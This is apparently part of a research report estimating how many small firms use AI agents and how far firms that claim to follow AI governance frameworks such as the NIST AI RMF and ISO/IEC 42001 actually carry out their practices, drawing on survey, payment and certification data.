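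The OECD describes the sample as non-representative. About three quarters of the AI users behind the agent figure were in Japan, and the whole survey had only 23 replies from the United States. Bianchini and colleagues also give 3.6% as the share of "AI Champions", a category that can include firms with customised AI and no agent. Still, they recruited firms through online platforms such as Amazon and Rakuten, where agents are probably more common than among small firms generally, so finding so few is some evidence that agents were still rare last winter.

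### Payments and commercial surveys

Payment records don't depend on what an owner thinks counts as AI. JPMorganChase's *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) uses the bank's records of 4.6 million American small firms and a list of more than 500 AI tools. By the end of 2025, 17.7% of the firms had paid for one of these tools at some point, up from 5.2% in 2023. The share was 26.1% among firms with employees and 15.3% among those without.

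These figures could be too high or too low as a measure of current use. A firm that paid for one month of a chatbot in 2023 and then cancelled still counts as an adopter. But JPMorganChase can't see free tools or AI features inside other software. The plumbing company pays for its AI receptionist as part of its scheduling bill, so that payment alone wouldn't make it count as an adopter. Payment records probably miss many agents bought this way.

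Surveys by companies with an interest in small businesses report much higher rates of AI use. Goldman Sachs' *AI Presents a Major Opportunity for Small Businesses* (2026) reports that 76% of 1,256 participants in the bank's own small-business programme used AI, although only 14% were fully integrating it into their core operations.

Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers, asked about agents specifically. TechInformed reports that its survey included 195 leaders of American companies with 10 to 99 employees. Of these, 34% were piloting agents to automate workflows, 41% were piloting them to support decisions, and 27% were expanding their use of agents for data analytics. However, only 69% were very or extremely confident that their leadership team agreed on what an AI agent is.

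The most detailed figures on what small firms build come from Pax8, a Denver company that sells AI and cloud software to small businesses through their IT providers. Its latest survey covered 1,150 business leaders in four countries. Constantin (2026), in *Two-thirds of small firms using AI now build their own tools*, reports that 67% of the firms that use AI had built at least one AI tool in regular use. Another 19% were working on prototypes, and 13% relied entirely on off-the-shelf products. The share with a home-built tool in use was 81% in the US, 76% in Sweden, 54% in the UK and 52% in Germany.

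Among the builders, 52% were developing automated workflows that connect AI to other business systems, and 46% were building or testing agents that complete multi-step tasks on their own. In Sweden, 55% of builders were working on agents. All of these figures are shares of firms that already use AI or build with it, not of small businesses overall.

### Why the figures are so far apart

Goldman Sachs surveyed US businesses in late January and early February 2026 and found that 76% used AI. That is about four times the Census Bureau's figure for the same two weeks, which was between 17% and 19%.

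Much of that gap probably comes from how the surveys found their respondents. The Census Bureau samples American employers in general, while Goldman Sachs surveyed owners who had joined a programme for small businesses. Those owners may be more ambitious than most, or at least have more contact with people who recommend AI. Official OECD statistics for 2025 put AI use at 17% of small firms and 30% of medium-sized ones. Bianchini and colleagues attribute most of the difference between those figures and their own 61% to having recruited firms that already do business on digital platforms.

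Survey wording also affects the estimates. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked firms about AI used in "producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. It then broadened the question to any business function. Willison found that around 12% of the largest firms said yes in September 2025, and around 30% did by February 2026 under the new question. Some of that rise must be real growth, but nobody can separate it from the effect of the change in wording.

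Much of the spread in British estimates may come from how strictly each survey defines AI use. SME Web's *Only a fifth of small businesses regularly use AI* reports a survey in which 21% of small firms used AI regularly and 6% had embedded it in daily work across the business. IT Brief UK's *Most UK firms now use AI as SMEs see roles unchanged* (2026) reports a British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 54% of firms were actively using AI and 94% of respondents were small or medium-sized. The 21% figure comes from an online survey for Enterprise Nation, with a sample representative by region, size and sector. Online surveys can therefore produce low figures, even though their respondents are presumably comfortable with computers.

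Estimates also depend on who answers the survey. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that 69% of firms used AI. ONS suggests that executives take a broader view of the whole company, while other surveys pick up more direct use by workers or particular departments. ONS also found that 55% of employees used AI for work or education, compared with 35% of firms with ten or more employees. Some of those employees use tools that their employer hasn't counted and may not know about. Likewise, 35% of the AI-using firms in Pax8's survey had recently discovered AI that nobody had approved.

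*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that 18% of firms used AI in the winter of 2025–26. The figure is 32% when weighted by employment, meaning that 32% of employees worked at a firm that used AI. The weighted figure is higher because firms that used AI had more employees on average. The 18% figure is the right one for judging how many owners a piece of guidance has to reach.

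Finally, Pax8 sells AI to small businesses, and news that their competitors are all building agents is good for sales. This gives the company a reason to survey people who are involved with AI and to count modest projects as "built" tools, though it doesn't make the figures false. Pax8's finding that only 13% of AI-using firms rely entirely on off-the-shelf products is hard to reconcile with Bianchini and colleagues' result, in which 75% said off-the-shelf tools were the most advanced AI they used. Building AI tools became easier in the months between the two surveys, but probably not by enough to explain the difference.

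### From a share of builders to a share of all firms

With some assumptions, Pax8's figures can still give an estimate for small firms in general. Out of 1,000 American firms, about 250 use AI, according to the Census Bureau's latest count. If these firms build their own tools at the rate Pax8 found across its four countries, 67%, then 168 of them are builders. If 46% of the builders are building or testing an agent, that is 77 firms, or 7.7% of the original 1,000. Counting firms that were still prototyping as builders too would raise this to 9.9%.

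The estimate depends heavily on its inputs. *SMBs and AI* (Sivesind, 2026) reports that 61% of the more than 400 American small-business leaders in Pax8's previous survey actively used AI. Using that figure instead of the Census Bureau's more than doubles the result. The building rate is also open to doubt, since only 14% of the firms that used AI for text in DSIT's early 2025 survey had developed the tool themselves or adapted existing software.

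| Firms that use AI | AI users that build tools | Builders working on agents | Share of all firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25%, from Kent Applied | 67%, from Constantin | 46%, from Constantin | 7.7% |
| 61%, from Sivesind | 67% | 46% | 18.8% |
| 25% | 14%, from DSIT | 46% | 1.6% |

The second row is the least believable because it assumes that small firms in general use AI as much as Pax8's respondents do, which all the official evidence contradicts. Which of the other two is more plausible depends on how many ordinary AI users build agents. JPMorganChase's records suggest the lower rate, since 63% of the small firms that paid for AI in 2025 spent no more than $40 a month, about the price of one or two chatbot subscriptions. But DSIT's 14% dates from the spring of 2025, and a small firm can now build a simple agent cheaply.

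The calculation also has two faults that different inputs would not fix. It includes agents that a firm is only testing and may never use, which makes the estimate too high. It also leaves out firms that buy an agent ready-made, as 65% of the agent users in DSIT's survey had done, which makes the estimate too low. There is no good evidence on which error is larger.

### A range for agents

Firms that know they run agents should also report using AI, so if the Census Bureau's 25% is roughly right, the share of American firms that knowingly run agents can't be much higher. Upwork's 34% to 41% therefore can't describe small firms in general. The British figures on integration suggest that at most around 10% of British firms with fewer than ten employees knowingly ran agents last winter.

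At the other end, DSIT's 1.1% is from early 2025 and is almost certainly out of date. If every firm in the survey that planned to adopt agentic AI within two years did so on time, about 2.5% of British firms with five or more employees would have it by spring 2027. Such plans can be accurate. In early 2025, about 9% of American firms planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June the actual rate was in line with that (Federal Reserve, 2026). But DSIT asked only 50 firms when they planned to adopt agents, and a quarter gave no timetable. It also asked before most of the cheap products existed.

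A reasonable estimate is therefore that about 2% to 10% of firms with fewer than 250 employees use AI agents in late 2026. This is a judgement from several weak sources, mostly British and American, and the surveys that measured agents most directly all point to the lower end. Most of their fieldwork is nearly a year old or older, so it predates recent products such as the agent for small businesses that Meta launched in September. The evidence is too thin to give separate ranges for firms with fewer than 50 or fewer than ten employees.

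There is no way to give a range for how many firms run an agent without realising it. The plumbing company's owner, for example, might answer no to a question about agents, and perhaps to one about AI as well. Still, even 2% of a population the size of JPMorganChase's sample would be 92,000 businesses.

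## How many firms say they follow a framework, and how many do what it asks

Most firms that use AI say in surveys that they have some AI standard or set of guidelines in place, but far fewer carry out the practices that such standards call for. The best evidence comes from an Australian survey in which the same people answered questions about both. It left out firms with fewer than 20 employees, so the evidence on businesses the size of the plumbing company comes from surveys with simpler questions, such as whether the firm has a written AI policy.

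### The Australian Responsible AI Index

Fifth Quadrant's *Australian Responsible AI Index 2025* reports an online survey of 418 people, conducted between 2 April and 5 May 2025. Each had significant influence over AI strategy at an organisation that had at least 20 employees and was using or introducing AI. Chief information and technology officers were the largest group, at a fifth of the sample. Of the 418 organisations, 97 had 20 to 99 employees and another 97 had 100 to 249.

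Fifth Quadrant, a market research company, asked organisations about 45 practices, such as setting up an AI risk committee, testing systems regularly and telling customers when they are dealing with AI. Each organisation earned two points for every practice it had in place and one for every practice it planned. Fifth Quadrant grouped the practices into five areas, scaled each area to 20 points, and added them up to a score out of 100. The average score was 43, one point lower than in 2024.

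Because plans earn points, an organisation that planned all 45 practices but had carried out none would score 50. That would put it in the second-highest of the four groups, which Fifth Quadrant calls "Implementing". The number of practices in place is a better guide to what an organisation does.

| Group | Score | Share of organisations | Practices in place, on average | Claim at least one standard or guideline |
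|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | 0–24 | 17% | 4–5 | 81% |
| Developing | 25–49 | 48% | 11–12 | 96% |
| Implementing | 50–69 | 23% | 18–19 | 97% |
| Leading | 70–100 | 12% | 32–33 | 100% |

Each of the 45 practices was in place at fewer than half of the organisations. The most common, at 49%, was keeping full documentation of how the AI was developed, including its data sources, architecture and training. That figure may be too high, because more than two thirds of the organisations used AI that other companies had built, and a firm that only buys AI can't document how the vendor trained it. Some respondents probably counted whatever paperwork they had.

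The National AI Centre, which publishes Australia's official guidance for businesses, sponsored the Index. Fifth Quadrant also advises organisations on responsible AI, so it may gain clients if firms conclude they are doing badly. Neither the sponsorship nor the advisory work gives Fifth Quadrant an obvious reason to exaggerate how many firms claim to follow a standard.

### Claimed standards and actual practices

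Fifth Quadrant asked organisations which AI standards or guidelines they had in place. The most common answer was Australia's AI Ethics Principles (46%), followed by the organisation's own guidelines (43%), the ISO standard for AI management systems (36%), Australia's Voluntary AI Safety Standard (33%), the NIST AI RMF (17%) and the EU's ethics guidelines (11%). Only 6% said they had none.

In the Emerging group, 81% claimed to follow a standard or guideline but had only four or five of the 45 practices in place. This is slightly less damning than it sounds, because an organisation's own guidelines count, and those might be half a page on what staff shouldn't paste into ChatGPT. A firm could follow such a page fully and still have only a handful of the practices.

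The same explanation doesn't work for ISO/IEC 42001, which 20% of the Emerging group (about 14 organisations) said they had in place. It's hard to see how a typical member of this group could meet all the standard's requirements and report only four or five practices.

Across the whole sample, 36% of organisations claimed the ISO standard, which requires an organisation to assign responsibilities for its AI, but only 25% had clearly designated roles for responsible AI use. Even if all the organisations with designated roles also claimed the standard, 11% of the sample, or about three in ten of the claimants, would have claimed it without something it requires. The true share is probably higher, since some organisations with designated roles presumably didn't claim the standard.

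Fifth Quadrant also got inconsistent answers when it asked about the same thing in two ways. At least three quarters of respondents agreed that they had a timely process for people to challenge the use or results of their AI. But when given a list of practices, only 36% said they had developed a formal process for challenging AI decisions. The word "formal" may explain some of the difference, since a business whose customers can ring the owner has an informal process. Still, it's easier to agree with a flattering statement than to tick a specific item, and naming a standard is more like agreeing with a flattering statement.

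Fifth Quadrant (2025) overstates a similar gap in human oversight. Its summary of the Index says that 58% of organisations were confident in their human oversight, while only 23% had fully implemented it. The 23% refers to special oversight measures for AI that learns or acts autonomously. Having a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions matches the confidence question more closely, and 37% had that. Using this figure reduces the gap from 35 percentage points to 21, which is still large.

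The 23% is more useful for judging how firms oversee agents. In the Index, 37% of organisations said they used AI agents. Even if all the organisations with special oversight measures were agent users, that would leave 14% of the sample running agents without them, which is more than a third of the agent users. (The 37% is far above any sensible estimate for businesses in general, because Fifth Quadrant surveyed only organisations that had adopted AI or were doing so.)

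Fifth Quadrant later turned the Index into an online self-assessment. *Most Australian AI has no safety net* reports that the nearly 250 organisations that completed it scored 44 on average. Of these, 45% had set up a risk or governance committee, but only 17% had oversight suited to autonomous systems, and 21% had a way to remedy harm their AI caused to members of the public. Another 25% planned to add oversight for autonomous systems, and the plan itself would have earned them a point.

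The self-assessment and Index samples are quite different, although their average scores, 43 and 44, are nearly identical. In the self-assessment, 31% of organisations were in the lowest group and 21% in the highest, compared with 17% and 12% in the Index. Organisations also chose to take the self-assessment, so they can't represent those that have never thought about it. The similar averages are therefore weak evidence for Fifth Quadrant's view that the score fairly reflects the national picture.

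These answers come from one person at each organisation, often someone who was responsible for the AI programme and had a reason to describe it favourably. Survey designers can estimate how much people exaggerate by listing a made-up standard and counting who ticks it. Fifth Quadrant listed only real standards, so there is no way to tell how many respondents ticked names because they sounded right.

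### Counting certificates

An outside auditor's certificate is better evidence than a firm's own claim, so another way to check the ISO claims is to count certificates. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025), a summary of ISO's annual count, gives totals for 16 standards, but ISO/IEC 42001 isn't among them. For scale, ISO/IEC 27001, the older standard for information security, had 96,709 certificates.

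The remaining counts are unofficial, and both suggest that very few organisations hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry compilations that put the number at about 350 worldwide by mid-2026. Explore Agentic, an anonymous online glossary, says the total had passed 100 by late January 2026. Neither source is strong, though NovelVista trains people in the standard and would presumably prefer a bigger number.

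In the Index, 36% of 418 Australian organisations, or about 150, said in the spring of 2025 that they had the standard in place. Nine months later, Explore Agentic counted only about a hundred certified organisations worldwide. These unofficial counts could be badly wrong without changing the conclusion. Even if the estimate for mid-2026 were ten times too low, and 3,500 organisations were certified worldwide, it would still be very unlikely that 150 of them had been in an online panel of 418 Australians a year earlier.

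Accredited auditors were also scarce. Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, reports that only four certification bodies had accreditation for this standard from the joint accreditation system of Australia and New Zealand in September 2026. Britain's national accreditation service approved its first certification body for the standard in January 2026, according to CEPA, a think tank. Some certification bodies audited firms before gaining accreditation, but few firms could have held an accredited certificate when Fifth Quadrant ran its survey.

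The gap therefore shows that outside auditors had checked very few of the 150 claims, but the claims could still be true. A firm can buy the standard and set up everything it requires without paying for an audit, and Fifth Quadrant asked only what was in place. That would be a sensible choice for a twelve-person company with no customer demanding a certificate.

Some respondents may also have ticked the ISO answer by mistake. It read "ISO – AI Management System Standard", without a number, and someone whose company has an ISO certificate for information security might well have chosen it. Others may have been thinking of a supplier's certificate. CEPA lists Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM as certified, at least some of them only for parts of their AI operations. If the plumbing company's agent runs on a model from one of these companies, an auditor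 has looked at how the developer manages AI, but not at whether the plumbing company should let the agent pay refunds.

The figure on designated roles is stronger evidence than the missing certificates that firms claim to follow the standard without doing what it requires. A firm can follow the standard without being audited, but it still has to assign responsibilities, and many of the firms that said they followed it hadn't.

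Certificate counts are even less informative about small firms. ISO breaks its totals down by country and industry, but not by the size of the certified organisation. One certificate can also cover several sites, and the 96,709 information security certificates cover 179,877 sites. So even if next year's count included a total for ISO/IEC 42001, it would not show whether any certificate belonged to a twelve-person firm.

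Even the totals for long-established standards need to be read with care. The number of ISO/IEC 27001 certificates appears to have doubled in a year, from 47,291 in 2023, and the number for health and safety management nearly tripled. Much of this growth could come from better reporting, since it's hard to believe that so many firms passed an audit in twelve months. Mesopartner, writing about an earlier count, explains that the totals are hard to compare over time because important certification bodies take part in some years and not in others.

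It's easier to check a single firm. The International Accreditation Forum's CertSearch database (IAF, 2025) lets a buyer, or its purchasing software, look up whether a supplier's accredited certificate is genuine. A property manager could check the plumbing company's ISO claim there in a few minutes. It couldn't check a claim to follow the NIST framework this way, because that framework has no comparable certificate. For the same reason, no register can confirm whether the 17% in the Index who said they follow it actually do.

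### Smaller and larger firms

Organisations with 20 to 99 employees scored 40 on average in the Index, compared with 41 for those with 100 to 249, 45 for those with 250 to 999, and 47 for those with 1,000 or more. Fifth Quadrant describes small businesses as falling behind. In its figures, 9% of the smallest organisations reached the Leading group, compared with 21% of the largest.

But the difference is small compared with how much both groups leave out. On average, the smallest organisations had 13 of the 45 practices in place and the largest had 16, so even the largest were missing nearly two thirds of the list. If frameworks fail to reach small firms, a lack of staff can't be the only reason, because organisations with plenty of staff haven't adopted most of the practices either.

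Experience seems to matter more than size. Organisations that had used AI for at least four years scored 54, compared with 42 for those with less experience. Among AI users, 35% of the largest organisations had used it that long, but only 12% of the smallest, so part of the gap between large and small may exist because large companies started earlier. If so, small firms might catch up without any new guidance. But the organisations that started early may always have been better run.

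Small and large firms also choose different practices. Among the largest organisations, the most common was documenting how the AI was developed (57%). Among the smallest, it was writing best-practice guidelines (42%), followed by an internal communication programme to support employees. Their third most common practice was a way for people to intervene in critical AI decisions (39%). The average for the whole sample was 37%, so small firms were not behind on the practice that probably matters most for an agent.

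The Index is a poor measure of how safe an agent is, at any size of firm. None of its 45 practices limits what an AI system can spend or which accounts it can reach. If the plumbing company capped daily refunds and separated the inbox from the payment account, those steps would clearly count only as special oversight for autonomous systems. That is one of 13 practices in its area, so it would add about 1.5 points out of 100. Writing a leaflet about how the agent works could add more, because each of the six practices under explainability is worth 3.3 points.

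The Index does include one practice that small firms badly need, assessing a vendor's claims about performance, but it ranked last. Only 21% of organisations had done this when planning to use a model whose workings they couldn't see, and even in the Leading group only half had. Some organisations may not have planned to use such a model, but more than two thirds use AI from other companies, so that can't explain most of the remaining 79%. Fifth Quadrant doesn't break the figure down by organisation size.

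### Policies and awareness in smaller British firms

The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* covers firms with fewer than 20 employees, including sole traders. DSIT commissioned the survey and publishes the results as official statistics. It is planning AI guidance for small firms but has no product to sell. The survey asked 1,870 businesses that use AI whether they had a policy or guidelines on AI and whether they knew of any regulatory guidance, but it didn't ask about any framework by name.

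Only 17% of the British AI users surveyed had a policy or guidelines. 5% had a formal written policy, and 12% had something informal. The survey's executive summary mistakenly gives 17% as the share with *no* policy, which is the reverse of the detailed results.

Written policies were much more common in larger businesses. Among AI users, 3% of sole traders had one, compared with 8% of firms with up to nine employees, 17% of those with 10 to 49, 22% of those with 50 to 249 and 56% of large businesses. Informal guidance didn't vary with size, which makes sense because the owner of a very small firm can just tell people. In construction, though, only 3% of AI users had even informal guidance.

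For a firm with an agent, the most important part of a policy is probably which files and data the AI can access. Of the businesses with any policy or guidelines, 62% said theirs covered this, which is about 11% of AI users. The rest may still have sensible settings, perhaps because the vendor chose them, but nobody at the business has written down what the AI should be allowed to access.

Of the AI users, 53% had at least heard of AI regulatory guidance, but only 10% understood what it involved, compared with 40% of large businesses. Among those that had heard of it, 19% found it clear and easy to understand, and 22% disagreed. In construction, only 5% found it clear. The data protection regulator's guidance was clear to more firms: 46% of businesses that handle personal data found it clear, and 26% of those in construction did.

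Of the businesses that understood the AI guidance, 30% had a written policy and 24% an informal one, compared with 1% and 6% of those that knew of no guidance. Nearly half of those that understood it still had no policy of any kind. Explaining the guidance to more firms might not produce more policies, because large businesses are more likely both to understand the guidance and to have a policy, and a firm that has decided to write a policy will probably look for guidance first.

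### What Pax8's customers and their peers report

Pax8's American figures are higher. Pax8 (2026) reports that 23% of firms had a documented AI policy in the second quarter of the year, while 61% actively used AI. The polling company Propeller Insights ran the survey, which covered 402 business leaders involved in technology decisions at firms with 5 to 499 employees. The margin of error for the whole sample is about five percentage points.

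The 23% is a share of all the firms, including those that don't use AI, so it can't be compared directly with the British figures. Firms experimenting with AI made up 29% of the total, and 11% of them had a documented policy, which accounts for about three of the 23 percentage points. If all the remaining policies belonged to active users, about a third of active users had one. That is well above the 17% to 22% of British AI users with 10 to 249 employees that have a written policy. Some of the difference may be real, but Pax8 spoke only to people involved in technology decisions, who are more likely than an average owner to know of a policy or to have written it.

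Pax8's press release presents the IT providers that sell its software as the answer to weak governance, so a low figure for policies is good for its business. Its figure is still higher than the British one, which makes it less likely that Pax8 skewed the result.

Its third-quarter survey came closer to practice, covering whether firms that build their own AI tools review them. Constantin reports that the share of these firms with a formal, documented review ranged from 23% in the UK to 45% in Sweden. In the US it was 36%, and another 41% said they had a consistent but undocumented review. That second answer is hard to interpret. At the plumbing company it might mean that the office manager tests every change to the refund workflow before it goes live, or that the IT firm tells the owner, when asked, that everything is working.

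In the same survey, 35% of AI-using firms across the four countries had recently discovered unapproved AI, known as shadow AI. The share was 55% in Sweden, 42% in the US, 24% in the UK and 19% in Germany.

Sweden had the most formal review and also the most shadow AI, while the UK had the least formal review and one of the lowest rates of shadow AI. This is probably because a firm has to look for unapproved tools to find them, and a tool can only be unapproved where there is an approval process. Swedish firms were also the most likely to be building agents, so they may have had more to find. The 19% in Germany could mean that German staff follow the rules, or that nobody had checked. If a plumbing company has no policy, a plumber who connects his own AI assistant to the company's calendar isn't breaking a rule, and the owner might not count it as shadow AI.

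Neither Pax8 survey, as reported, links these answers to a particular framework. The review figures also cover everything firms build, so they don't show whether builders check agents more carefully than spreadsheet macros.

### Checking outputs before they reach customers

Fifth Quadrant also runs the National AI Centre's SME AI Pulse, a survey that covers specific practices and includes very small Australian firms. The National AI Centre's *How we collect data on AI adoption* lists the questions and the size bands, the smallest of which is zero to four employees. Firms choose from ten practices, including checking AI results before they affect customers, limiting which tasks AI can do, training staff, and giving customers a way to raise concerns.

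Saadeldin reports that in the three months to February 2026, about half of the firms that used AI checked its outputs before they affected customers. This was the most common safeguard. Far fewer firms were open with customers about using AI or had a process for complaints. Saadeldin works for the centre, which wants more small firms to adopt AI and to use it responsibly, but these results don't suggest that either goal is close.

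Half is a fairly good rate of checking outputs for firms that mostly use AI to write text and analyse data. But agents weaken this safeguard more than any other, because they act without waiting for anyone to read their output. A firm could truthfully report in the Pulse that it checks its AI's outputs, thinking of its marketing emails, while its agent pays refunds that nobody has reviewed.

The question's wording also lets firms count practices they only plan to start. Each option covers both present and future, such as "We/We will check AI results", because firms that only intend to introduce AI within a year answer the question too. Saadeldin's figure covers only current users, but they could still have ticked practices they had not yet started.

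Figures like these can change meaning when others repeat them. Howays (2025), a business website, reports that 43% of small firms verify AI results before they reach customers, 38% regularly review outputs for accuracy, and 36% adhere to best-practice guidelines. It also says that 83% of small firms that adopt AI "implement at least one responsible AI framework", but cites only "research" as the source.

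The three practices closely match items in the Pulse, and the centre had launched a dashboard of such answers earlier that year. But the published Pulse questionnaire doesn't mention any framework. If the 83% also comes from the Pulse, then most likely 83% of firms ticked at least one practice on the list and somebody later changed "practice" to "framework". A firm that had only told its staff to double-check ChatGPT would then count as following a responsible AI framework. The figure shouldn't be used as evidence of adoption unless someone can produce the survey behind it.

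### Very small firms, frameworks and agents

None of these surveys measures how many firms with fewer than 20 employees both run an agent and follow a framework.

| Survey | Smallest firms included | Frameworks by name | Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible AI Index, from Fifth Quadrant | 20 employees | Yes | Yes, but framework use isn't given for agent users |
| SME AI Pulse, from the National AI Centre | No employees | No | Not in the published questions |
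| *UK Business Data Survey 2026* | Sole traders | No, only "regulatory guidance" | Only tools that make decisions automatically |
| US survey, second quarter of 2026, from Pax8 | 5 employees | None reported | None reported |

The Pulse comes closest to covering very small firms. Its questions may already have changed, since Saadeldin's results mention agentic AI and the published questionnaire doesn't. Adding a question about which of a few named frameworks the firm uses would give a first estimate of awareness or claimed use among very small firms. Firms could still overclaim, so it would be worth including a made-up framework in the list to help detect this.

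More analysis of the Index wouldn't fill the gap. If the 97 organisations with 20 to 99 employees used agents at the same rate as the whole sample, only about 36 would be agent users. An estimate of framework use from 36 answers could be wrong by 16 percentage points in either direction, and it would exclude firms as small as the plumbing company.

Very small firms that run agents are hard to survey because they are rare. If 5% of small firms run one, which is plausible, a survey of 400 firms will find about 20. Getting a useful estimate would require surveying several thousand firms or getting a list of agent users from a company like Jobber.

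The Australian Bureau of Statistics runs a survey of about the right size. Its *Business adoption of Artificial Intelligence accelerates in 2024–25* draws on nearly 7,000 businesses and announces extra questions on AI for the 2026–27 round, but doesn't say whether they will cover agents or frameworks. The bureau collected the 2024–25 answers between October 2025 and February 2026, so on the same timetable it would start asking the new questions in October 2027.

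## Why using a framework may not change what a firm does

Suppose the owner of the plumbing company spends a weekend working through the NIST framework. The company now has a list of its AI systems and a page that names the office manager as reviewer, but the agent can still send twenty $95 refunds to a stranger's card. The owner may not have spotted the danger, or may have run out of time to address it. The IT firm may be the only one able to change the refund workflow. The framework may suit other kinds of AI better than this agent, or the owner may doubt that more paperwork would help.

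The right remedy depends on which of these explanations is correct. Training would help an owner who had missed the danger, but not one who needs the IT firm's password. Researchers have rarely watched a small firm apply a framework to an agent, so the evidence comes from studies of a simulated lender and a certified start-up, and from interviews and surveys about AI in general.

### Lack of authority and poor fit: a simulated lender

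In *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, Simons and Broniatowski (2026) tested the NIST framework at an imaginary consumer lender. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles: a senior executive, an executive who runs one line of business, a middle manager, and a "system owner", the employee closest to the AI system in daily use. Each time, they gave the model the framework, a role and a problem, and asked it to explain how it would use the framework, who had the authority to act, and how its plan would affect the risk.

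The lender had two AI systems, a conventional scoring model that estimates how risky a loan is and a language-model assistant for the underwriters, who decide on loans. With each system, the characters faced three problems: a borderline rejection with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, and staff who had drifted from the intended way of working and relied on the system too much. The researchers ran each of the 24 combinations of role, system and problem five times, which gave them 120 answers.

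A language model also marked the answers, using a rubric the researchers had set in advance. It judged whether each answer turned the framework into tasks for that character, whether those tasks created "governance value", and whether they plausibly reduced risk. Tasks created governance value only if they improved the lender's ability to see a problem, decide what to do about it or fix it. A policy or a dashboard did not count by itself. To count as reducing risk, the tasks also needed a concrete mechanism, such as a change in how underwriters used the assistant, that would make harm less likely or less severe.

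| Answers that... | Scoring model | Language-model assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Turned the framework into local tasks | 60 of 60 | 60 of 60 |
| Created governance value | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| Plausibly reduced risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

Governance value depended heavily on rank. All 30 of the senior executive's answers created governance value, compared with 18 of 30 for the line executive, six for the middle manager and three for the system owner. The system owner's answers showed the same understanding of the problem and of who was responsible for what, but they mostly proposed checks and reports that somebody else would have to act on. Simons and Broniatowski attribute the difference to authority. Staff who work with the system notice trouble first, but their superiors have the power to pause the system or pay for a fix.

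Part of this result follows from the definition of success. The scores for governance value rose and fell with the scores for whether the work reached someone who could act on it, and an executive can already act on it. The gap between 30 and three therefore mostly reflects the hierarchy that the roles imply. The result still fairly describes how a framework can fail in a large organisation, but the 120 answers weren't needed to show that executives have more authority than system owners.

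A scoring model has thresholds, test results and recorded reasons for each rejection, which a lender can check and adjust. The assistant's risks came from how underwriters used it, including what it led them to notice and how much they trusted it. The scorer judged that the framework fully fitted the scoring model in all 60 answers, but the assistant in only 33. Having authority didn't make up for the poorer fit. Among the answers that created governance value, 17 of 27 for the scoring model also reduced risk, compared with five of 30 for the assistant. None of the 19 answers in which the framework fitted the assistant poorly reduced risk.

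Over-reliance on the assistant was the hardest problem. Seven of the 20 answers about it created governance value and none reduced risk, although the scorer found a full fit in 16. The characters could describe how the underwriters had come to rely on the assistant too much, but they had no convincing way to stop it.

The lender and its staff are invented, and all 120 answers come from one model, GPT-5.5. A statistical test suggests that the difference in risk reduction isn't due to chance, but this only means that asking the model again would probably give a similar result. Simons and Broniatowski describe their scoring as diagnostic and don't claim to have validated it. They studied one industry and no small firms. They also argue that the test was lenient, because their characters knew unusually well who was in charge of what. That may be so, but a character answering a single prompt can't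 complain to an executive in person, as a real system owner could.

The study started from an apparent gap between knowing the framework and adopting it. As evidence of the gap, Simons and Broniatowski cite a 2025 article by Kolo in the *Asian Journal of Research in Computer Science* on barriers to "RMF adoption in mid-sized enterprises", but they don't describe its sample or method. The citation is poor evidence about AI frameworks, because the article's title doesn't mention AI and "NIST RMF" usually means an older framework for cybersecurity risk, which NIST developed in 2010 for federal agencies and other organisations, according to *Automating the RMF* (2025). Mid-sized enterprises are also mostly much larger than the plumbing company. The Australian survey, in which firms claimed to use the ISO standard without assigning the responsibilities it requires, is better evidence of the gap.

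### Authority in a company with one boss

The plumbing company's owner holds most of the lender's four roles at once. They can read a transcript, see that the agent promised a free repair, and have the office manager change its instructions the same morning, without writing a report for a committee. If frameworks failed mainly because the people who know about a problem lack the authority to fix it, small firms should do better than large ones.

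But some of the authority lies outside the company, with the IT firm, the software vendor and the developer. If the owner wants a daily cap on refunds, the IT firm has to add it, perhaps for a fee. The simulation measured whether the causes of a risk, the evidence about it and the means of correcting it were all within the organisation's reach. On this measure, the scoring model got full marks in all 60 answers and the assistant in 34. A company that rents its agent from one supplier and has another connect it would probably do worse than the lender.

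The owner also has no staff to gather information, as the lender's executives did. Reading all the agent's transcripts would take two hours a week, at 40 conversations and three minutes each. An owner who skips them can correct the agent but won't know when it needs correcting. At the lender, by contrast, junior staff can see what is wrong but can't get anyone to act.

The plumbing company's agent is more like the assistant than the scoring model, because it is built on a language model and much of the risk depends on how people supervise it. An office manager who approves refunds without reading them repeats the underwriters' over-reliance on a smaller scale. The agent is also more dangerous in one respect, because it can pay a refund itself, whereas the assistant advised a person who made the loan decision.

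Payments are easier to govern than conversations, though. A refund has an amount, a date and a recipient, so the owner can cap refunds, count them and compare them with past jobs, much as the lender adjusts a score threshold. The owner can't set a comparable limit on what the agent tells a caller about a warranty. If the simulation's results apply here, a framework would help the company more with the agent's payments than with what it tells callers.

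### No visible benefit

*Engaged AI Governance* (Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos, 2026) studies a small start-up that makes AI software for training and guiding industrial workers. Jarvers is its AI governance officer, and about ten people work there in development and related jobs. The company holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, so it had already done much more than most firms that claim to follow a standard. Yet before the study, AI governance existed mainly in Jarvers's head and "in documentation others rarely engaged with".

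In November 2025, eight of the staff (seven engineers and developers and a product owner) spent 90 minutes working through 14 requirements drawn from the EU's AI Act. Management thought it could spare no more time. The group proposed ways to meet each requirement and charted the proposals by impact and effort.

The developers' ratings depended largely on who would benefit. They valued logging what the AI did because they already wanted to trace errors that customers reported, and one tool could do both. Telling users that they were dealing with AI took little effort because the product already did so. The developers rated formal risk management and technical documentation as low impact and high effort, which put them in the part of the chart called the "Money Pit". They already looked for risks while testing and debugging, and they thought the formal process would mainly help auditors.

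The resulting plan included explaining the company's certified risk management process to its own development team. Even a careful auditor could have approved the process, since a company can have sound procedures that few of its staff use.

After the workshop, seven of the eight participants agreed that AI governance competes with product quality for limited time and resources. The workshop did improve some attitudes, and one participant now saw governance as "less like a necessary evil". Jarvers and Papakyriakopoulos don't know whether this improvement would last through months of deadlines.

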